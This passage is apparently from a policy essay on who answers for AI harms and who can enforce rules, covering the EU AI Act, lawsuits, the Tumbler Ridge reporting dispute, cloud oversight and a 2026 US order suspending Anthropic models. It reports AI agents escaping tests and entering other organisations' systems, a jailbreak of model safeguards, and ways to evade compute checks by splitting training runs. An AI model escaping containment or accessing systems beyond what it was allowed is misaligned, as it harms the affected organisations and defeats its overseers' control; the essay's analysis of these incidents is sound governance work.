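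The affected organisations had to rely on their own defences. The models mostly got in by basic means, so ordinary precautions such as replacing exposed login details might have kept some of them out. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the intrusion. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model with weak safeguards, and it helped protect the company from a model that its developer had not yet contained.

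Criminal law fits these incidents poorly. Unauthorised access offences usually require a person to have known or intended that the access was unauthorised, and a tester who believed the whole network was simulated had no such knowledge.

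## Who answers when something goes wrong

A company whose systems a runaway test has entered may learn that nobody committed a crime, but it will still want to know what happened and who will put it right. Whether anyone has to tell it is a matter of accountability. Chaturvedi and colleagues take their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. For any AI system, that comes down to four questions:

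- Who must explain?
- To whom?
- On what evidence?
- With what consequence?

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. A software company built the tool on a developer's hosted model. The tool ranks a qualified woman last because of a gap in her career, and the employer rejects her. If accountability works, the employer must explain the decision to her and, if she complains, to a tribunal. The tribunal can use the tool's records and the recruiter's notes as evidence, and can order compensation.

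A party can contribute to a harm, or be able to prevent it, without being accountable for it. The developer's choice of training data may have contributed to the low ranking, but that alone does not oblige the developer to explain itself to the applicant. The host could have blocked the request, but it has to answer for letting the request through only if a law, a contract or some other standard required it to act.

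Legal liability is closer to accountability, but either can exist without the other. A company can pay damages in a settlement without explaining anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues call such liability without accountability "punishment without proof". A minister may also have to explain a failure to parliament without owing anyone money.

### The problem of many contributors

Spreading controls among several companies may weaken accountability. When many people contribute to a result and none of them sees the whole, each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials.

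In the hiring example, the employer can say it relied on the software company's assurances. The software company can say the model's behaviour changed after an update. The developer can point to its usage policy, which may require a qualified person to review every recommendation, as Anthropic's does. All three statements may be true, and the applicant cannot check any of them.

Batzolis and colleagues identify three points at which responsibility passes from one group to another. First, the people who gather training data give it to those who build the model, along with records of where it came from. No outside body checks that these records are complete. Next, the developer releases the model with its documentation, and later actors inherit any gaps. Finally, the organisation that uses the system takes over human oversight, logging, and telling people they are dealing with AI, though it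 usually cannot see the developer's choices.

Batzolis and colleagues read all 22 provisions that apply from release onwards as calling for evidence, but only one of the 11 on data and model building. An employer could therefore have complete records of how it used a hiring tool and still be unable to explain why the model penalises career gaps.

Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a framework that names someone to answer at each of four layers.

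| Layer | Who answers | Evidence in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | Developer, and anyone who fine-tuned the model | Model version, test results, record of training data |
| Application | Software company and employer | Instructions to the model, filters, logs of rankings |
| Human review | Recruiter and employer | What the recruiter saw, changed or approved |
| Governance and redress | Employer, as a company | Named roles, audits, complaints and what followed |

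An employer's management can give orders about the last three layers, at least within its own organisation, but it has no authority over the model's developer. It can choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on whatever the law requires of the developer. It usually cannot compel the developer even to announce an update. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability fails most often at this boundary between employer and developer.

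That is a judgement drawn from other people's research, and nobody has tested the framework in a working organisation. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. An agent may finish an action before anyone can review it, so Chaturvedi and colleagues say that people would have to authorise actions in advance and be able to interrupt or reverse them.

### What logs and contracts add

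Dividing the work between companies can also leave better records. Inside one company, an engineer may loosen a filter after a conversation that nobody writes down. When a request passes between two companies, both can log it. They can also specify in their contract who tests the system, keeps which records, gives notice of changes and pays if something fails. If the software company promised to test for bias and did not, the employer can sue it.

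This reply answers part of the objection, since several companies that keep good records may be easier to hold to account than one that keeps none. But the applicant has no contract with the software company or the developer. A contract can also move the cost of a failure from one company to another without requiring either to explain the failure to her, and small buyers often have to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

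A log records that a system produced an answer but does not show that the answer was right, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. The company under suspicion often holds the log and may delete it before anyone asks for it. Logs therefore help outsiders most when a court or regulator can demand them in time.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with some of this. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the rejected applicant, who would need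 to rely on employment or discrimination law.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A model provider places a general-purpose model on the market, a system provider places a finished AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. One company can hold all three roles.

| Role | Hiring example | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
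| Model provider | The developer | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; extra duties if it poses systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| System provider | The software company | For high-risk systems, manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| Deployer | The employer | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it | From 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |

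Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues give, but EU legislators postponed them. Some of the Act's other rules already apply. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

The documentation duty partly closes the gap between application and model by entitling the software company to learn what the model can do and where it fails. But the Act mainly makes companies answer to regulators, and it does not itself entitle the applicant to compensation.

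### When a change creates a new provider

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become a model provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines draw the line at one-third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the sum is:

modifier's threshold = (3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

Few application developers come near this threshold. Suppose the model has 200 billion weights, and the software company fine-tunes all of them on a billion tokens of recruitment text. By the usual approximation, that takes 6 × 200 billion × 1 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10^21, which is less than one eight-thousandth of the threshold. The company would have to train on about 8.3 trillion tokens to cross it. Many application developers do no training. They write instructions, connect documents and add tools, none of which counts toward the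 threshold.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines provide a substitute cutoff. For a model with systemic risk, it is one-third of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has to document only its own changes.

The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a change rather than its effect, so it misses small fine-tuning runs that remove a model's refusals.

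A separate rule for high-risk systems has no computation threshold. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on the system provider's duties without changing the model's weights. Once this rule takes effect, it will affect many more businesses than the one-third rule does.

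### How courts have divided responsibility

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent US case against both the operator of an AI application and its supplier. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, died by suicide. The defendants were the company that ran the app, its founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked.

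In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also kept Google in the case. A component supplier can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building its component into a defective product, and Garcia alleged that Google had done so. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment at that stage.

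A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, so this ruling did not establish what Google or Character Technologies had done. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether either company was liable. The ruling suggests that a supplier that helps design an application is more exposed to liability than one that only sells access to a model on standard terms.

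A case in California concerned the liability of a software supplier. Derek Mobley said that Workday's software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, the judge let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. That ruling, too, was about whether the case could continue.

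Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on the merits, rejecting this argument and ordering the airline to pay about C$800. The business that deployed the chatbot was responsible for it, regardless of who had supplied the software.

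OpenAI usually has no supplier to blame, because it trains ChatGPT's models, runs them and provides the application. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, which it said breached its terms. In an earlier case in Georgia, a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host had shown no damage.

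### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada raise the separate question of what a company must do once its own monitoring has found a possible danger. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and staff considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral. The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users had missed. The company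 found it only after her name became public.

What the reviewers believed is in dispute. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

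Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district have brought 41 lawsuits in a US federal court in California. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss them all. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a ruling of 3 December that ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December. OpenAI had wanted to keep them secret. The order excluded conversations about weapons and explosives and allowed narrow redactions. It did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

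One company, OpenAI, built the model, ran it, designed the application, closed the account and held the records. But nobody outside OpenAI could ask why its reviewers had gone no further than a ban, because nobody outside knew about the decision. The public learned of it after eight people had died, and needed a court order to see the logs. The lack of a forum where outsiders could question OpenAI did more to prevent accountability than any confusion about who had acted.

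The parties also disagree about which court should hear the case. OpenAI argued earlier that British Columbia was the better place. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

### Does knowledge create a duty?

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but courts make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff*, decided in 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

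Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the attacker. As McIntyre reports, OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

The comparison with therapists is imperfect. OpenAI's reviewers had only text and had never met the user. A California statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and a user may never name a target. But OpenAI also differs from a telephone company, which only carries messages, because its staff read the conversations and decided whether they were dangerous enough to pass on.

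Whatever the court decides, legislators could create a duty to report. Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that they should. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat, but AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for setting them badly. Since banning the attacker's account, OpenAI has loosened its criteria so that a user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary says it would now refer the same account. The decision not to refer it therefore depended heavily on a rule that the company could change by itself, which supports Giansante's argument.

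*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Canada's AI minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Without a reporting law, such a request relies mainly on political pressure.

The main argument against a duty to report users is that it would send the police to many harmless people. Suppose a company's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users intend an attack. If the company refers the most worrying tenth, the police receive 1,000 reports, at least 995 of them about people who were not planning an attack. These people will include novelists and people who are ill. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous, and people with violent thoughts may stop describing them to anyone. A report in June 2025 also might not have prevented the shooting eight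 months later.

A legal duty to report also raises constitutional problems that voluntary reporting may not. If a law requires companies to give private conversations to the police, the state obtains them without searching for them itself. Canada already has to consider this for its pending online safety bill. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

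The duty's effect on companies depends on what knowledge triggers it. If it arises only when staff have recognised a threat, a company can reduce its legal risk by reviewing less, but if it also covers threats the company should have recognised, the company has reason to monitor all its users more closely. US law on child sexual abuse images takes the first approach, requiring online services to report the images they find to a national clearing house but not to look for them. This works partly because the images are themselves illegal, whereas a violent conversation might be fiction or a plea for help.

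A broader EU rule, in the Digital Services Act, requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law was written for services that store what their users post, and it is unclear how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

A narrow duty to report would meet the strongest objections. It could apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious threat of violence. Reports could go first to specialists who can discard weak ones, much as banks report to a financial intelligence agency rather than to the local police. Giansante notes that Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. If reviewers also had to record why they did or did not refer an account, a court would later have evidence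 of the decision as well as the chat. A company could still avoid the duty by cutting back on review, so the law would need to require a minimum level of review for large services.

Canada's bill is not yet that precise. The government introduced it in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) says it would make chatbot companies act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. A protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number or calling the police. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) notes that the government has left dozens of key issues to later regulations. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

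### Users cut off by mistake

A company that fears being sued for missing an attacker can protect itself by banning more people, and it has less legal reason to worry about banning innocent ones.

In the US, a banned user's rights come mainly from a contract the company wrote. When users have sued social media companies for removing them, courts have mostly sided with the companies, relying on their terms, their free-speech rights and a federal statute that protects moderation. A wrongly banned ChatGPT or Claude subscriber might recover a prepaid fee, but would struggle to make the company explain the ban or restore the account.

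EU law gives users more protection. Consumer law can strike out an unfair term, such as one that lets a company end an open-ended contract without notice or a serious reason. The General Data Protection Regulation lets users ask for the personal data a company holds about them. If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually demand that a human reconsider it, and can contest the result.

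Uber drivers in the Netherlands relied on this rule after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic, and that the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had made them. A banned chatbot user would have to show a comparable effect, and a freelance programmer who loses a work tool has a better argument than someone who used it to plan holidays. The company could also defeat the claim by showing that its staff had properly reviewed the case. A bare assurance of review, like the one in a letter that a user received after October's passport bans, would not be enough.

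The Digital Services Act would also help, where it applies, by requiring hosting services to give specific reasons when they suspend an account. All but small online platforms must also run a complaints system and engage with independent dispute bodies. The same uncertainty about whether the Act covers chatbots affects these rights.

The rejected job applicant is in a stronger position than the banned user. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, she will be able to ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's part in the decision. In the US, lenders must already give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a model produced the score. These laws protect people when an AI system helps to make a decision about them, but they do little for someone a company has banned from using one.

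A person whom a company mistakenly reports to the police may have little recourse. Laws that require reports commonly protect those who report in good faith from lawsuits, and the police may not reveal who sent the report or what it contained. A reporting duty would therefore need its own way to correct mistakes, such as a right to learn of a report once any investigation has ended and to have a false one deleted.

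## Which actors can enforce rules

A right to have a false police report deleted is worth little unless somebody can make the police or the company comply, and the same goes for every other rule about AI use. An actor can enforce a rule if it meets four conditions:

- **Sight.** It can find out that someone is breaking the rule.
- **Power to stop.** It can prevent the use, or end it soon enough to matter.
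- **Authority.** A law or contract entitles it to act.
- **Reason to act.** It has a duty to act, or expects to be worse off if it doesn't.

Meeting three of them may not be enough. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI could read the attacker's messages and was free to call the police, but its reviewers had no reason to do so under the company's own threshold.

| Actor | Sight | Power to stop | Authority | Reason to act |
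|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests; requests on servers it runs; elsewhere, what the host shares | Retrain or withhold the model, close accounts it manages; cannot recall downloaded weights | Its contracts and usage policy | Reputation, lawsuits and fear of regulation, against lost sales |
| Cloud host | Requests, if it runs the model; otherwise the customer's name, chips and hours | Cut off a customer or a model it serves | Its contracts, and any law that requires it to act | Legal duties, against a lost customer; it may also own part of the developer |
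| Application developer | Its own customers and their tool calls | Disable a tool or an account in its product | Its contracts | Lawsuits and customers' complaints, often with few staff |
| Government | Mostly what companies report or investigators find | Orders, fines and licences, which a company usually has to carry out | Law | Public safety, but also trade, politics and its own use of the models |

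Governments have most of the legal authority to enforce rules, but companies hold most of the evidence and operate most of the technical controls. Enforcement therefore usually means that a government orders a company to act, and the result depends on what the company's systems can do.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments already make airlines check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar role for companies that own large data centres. Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train and serve the most capable models, and few companies can supply them. A regulator could therefore reach many developers through a handful of cloud companies, which would have four jobs:

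- **Securing** models against theft.
- **Keeping records** of who used how much computing, most of which they already do for billing.
- **Verifying** who the customer is, whether it is training a model or running one, and how much computing that took.
- **Enforcing** rules by slowing, suspending or refusing service.

If a developer tells the government that it trained several small models, none of which crossed a reporting threshold, the developer's cloud company can compare this claim with its own usage records and alert the government only if they don't match. The government can then have the claim checked without collecting every customer's records.

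A developer could try to avoid the check by splitting one training run among several cloud companies. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the run takes 10^27, ten equal shares would each reach the threshold, so the developer would need at least 11 suppliers. Heim and colleagues doubt that anyone could find that many with enough chips, let alone use them unnoticed. Their argument assumes that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much computation as the last. A developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP between only two suppliers and avoid the check, unless the suppliers compared records.

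Cloud companies can probably tell training from inference, but when a customer rents bare servers, they cannot identify the model or its training data without access to the customer's code and files. Heim and colleagues therefore rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but blocking a particular model as not yet possible without that access.

Some cloud companies also have little reason to enforce rules on AI developers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud company and its partner developer both gain when the developer moves quickly, so they have an incentive to file false reports together. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on such partnerships. They also warn that the cost of compliance could drive out smaller cloud companies,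 and that customers could move their work to countries with weaker rules.

The proposal was built around President Biden's Executive Order 14110, now revoked. Ansari argues that its reasoning also applies to inference because the same companies serve the finished models, although they would have to identify far more customers, many of whom send requests through programs.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

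The US government soon tested how precisely a company could exclude people from a model already in use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to a small group of Glasswing partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had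 90 minutes to comply. It adds that the US had mostly applied export controls to chips and computing, and had never before used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

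| A rule that excludes | What the host must know | Could Anthropic apply it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| People in a particular country | Where each user is | Roughly, since some users disguise their location |
| All but named organisations | Which organisation holds each account | Yes, for customers it had vetted |
| Foreign nationals anywhere | The citizenship of each person typing | No |

A French engineer in Chicago and an American at the next desk may use the same company account from the same network. Their employer probably knows their nationalities, but Anthropic did not, and it could not ask every employer within 90 minutes.

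The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic already dealt with Mythos users through their organisations, so it could readmit those organisations by name. It had no comparable list of organisations for Fable 5, which it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

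Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
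- to provide staff and computing for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do everything the Amazon report had shown, and that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

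A government that wants narrower orders can base them on information hosts already have or require hosts to collect more. Companies are moving towards collecting more. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. But a host can only exclude foreigners reliably if it also checks citizens, so under a more precise rule every user gives up some privacy.

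Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Bove points out that it had federal contracts and was preparing to go public, both good reasons to avoid a fight. A customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue, and alleges that its business suffered when its Canadian teams lost access.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a less strict process in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. According to *AI* (2026), a monthly report from the law firm Mintz, agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

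OpenAI was the next developer to release a leading model. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said that officials had asked it to start this way and that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration agreed to a broad launch on about 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

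The administration finished the framework for such reviews in early August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration did not publish the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. While officials review a model, its developer would keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.

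The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. But a mistaken approval would matter most for these models, because nobody could switch them off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when companies may release a model, all without a law from Congress. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, also thinks companies could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration,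 called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The administration denies that it approves releases. CNBC reported in July that a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would decide which partners could use new models. A White House official then told reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026).

The official is right about the text of the executive order, but the events fit the critics' account better. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, Anthropic turned them down and then received an order. Two cases in one month do not prove that every refusal would bring the same response, and no developer is known to have refused a request since.

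Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Publishing the hacking tests could let developers train models to pass them and help attackers learn from them. Those reasons for secrecy do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or a company's right of appeal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.

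Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order did not meet that standard. The Center for American Progress also thinks a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and concedes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to reserve the power to overrule the president.

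The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two House members released in June, would change who can enforce rules at each stage. It would require large developers to hire outside auditors. For three years, it would also bar states from specifically regulating how companies develop models, but states could still regulate what happens after deployment.

### When a developer's influence counts as a risk

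In the June case the government relied on Anthropic's ability to switch off its models, but in another dispute it treated Anthropic's continuing influence over them as a danger.

Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Two courts have reached different results, on designations made under different laws:

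- In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

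The government is understandably concerned that a supplier could disable a weapon system because it disapproved of a mission, which might get soldiers killed. The size of the risk depends on who runs the model. A developer that runs inference can change or stop the model at any time. If the military runs a fixed copy on its own servers, the developer can influence it only through what was trained into the weights and by supplying or withholding new versions. The military can test the copy before relying on it, though tests may miss a hidden tendency.

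A national security memorandum of 5 June addresses the same concern. Mintz reports that it requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without prior government approval. One week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off its customers. The two positions are consistent if the government aims to control when AI systems are shut off.

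The dispute shows how much a developer's ability to enforce account rules depends on who the customer is. Anthropic can close an ordinary customer's account for breaking its usage policy, but a government can reject the policy, switch to another supplier and use legal powers against the developer that no other customer has.

### The EU's powers and the US chip rule

A published law gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also impose fines, which the provider can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

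The Commission may soon use these powers in a major case for the first time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) says the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

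Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. If the exemption covers these incidents, a developer could cause real damage with an unreleased model without breaching the Act. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems, although their developers had not intended it. A provider's duties to manage systemic risk and report serious incidents also continue after release, so the companies have a weaker defence for any model that was already on the EU market. Whether the Act applies may therefore differ from one incident to the next.

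Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use chips they could not import. A US rule addressing this practice came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

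| | EU AI Act | US rule of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Those who supply or use advanced chips in data centres serving Chinese companies |
| Sight | Documents, incident reports, the Commission's own tests | What the data centre knows about its customers |
| Power to stop | Restricting the model's sale, fines | Refusing a licence |
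| Why companies comply | They want European customers | They want US-controlled chips |
| Main gap | Research before release, and models not offered in the EU | Hidden ownership, other countries' chips, models already trained |

The EU's powers concern a model and its risks. The US rule limits how much computing certain companies can get, whatever they use it for, so it affects a harmless translation model as much as one that can hack. But it can delay new open-weight models, which the Commission can do little about once they are public. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing entirely. The best open-weight models trail hosted ones by only months, so such a delay could widen the gap considerably.

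The rule also raises the same difficulty as the June order, though to a lesser degree. A data centre has to know whether its customer is a Chinese company, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. But data centres have far fewer large customers than Anthropic has users, and more time to investigate each one.

### Countries without developers or data centres

Most governments have no leading developer or large data centre that their inspectors can visit. They can write the same rules as the EU, but a company may choose to leave the market rather than comply.

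If a country copies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, a developer that earns 20% of its revenue there would face a fine equal to 15% of a year's local sales. It would probably pay and keep operating there. For a developer that earns 0.1% of its revenue there, the same fine would equal 30 years of local sales, and it would probably withdraw. A small country can avoid this by setting smaller fines, but those may be too small to influence a large company. Countries that act together, as EU members do, have a better chance of enforcing their rules because they account for more of a developer's revenue.

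A small country has much more control over the people and organisations inside it than over AI companies abroad. It can require its hospitals, banks and employers to keep logs, have staff review decisions and use only approved tools. It can also prosecute residents who misuse a model and make local companies protect their servers. The government can enforce these rules wherever the model runs, because it can inspect and fine the local organisation. But the rules do not let the government read logs held abroad, retrain a model or close a foreigner's account. Even a larger country such as Canada had to ask OpenAI to review the company's flagged messages again.

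Agreements between governments could provide some of the information that governments lack. Heim and colleagues suggest that US cloud companies could report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government, if it is a US ally. This would help a government with no data centres learn which of its companies were training or running large models. The current US framework offers allies less certainty. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to new models.

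These countries also have to plan for losing access to a model they did not restrict themselves. A hospital outside the US that relied on Fable 5 in June could not appeal the order. Its best protection would have been to keep a second supplier or an open-weight model ready.

### Whether concentrated control protects the public

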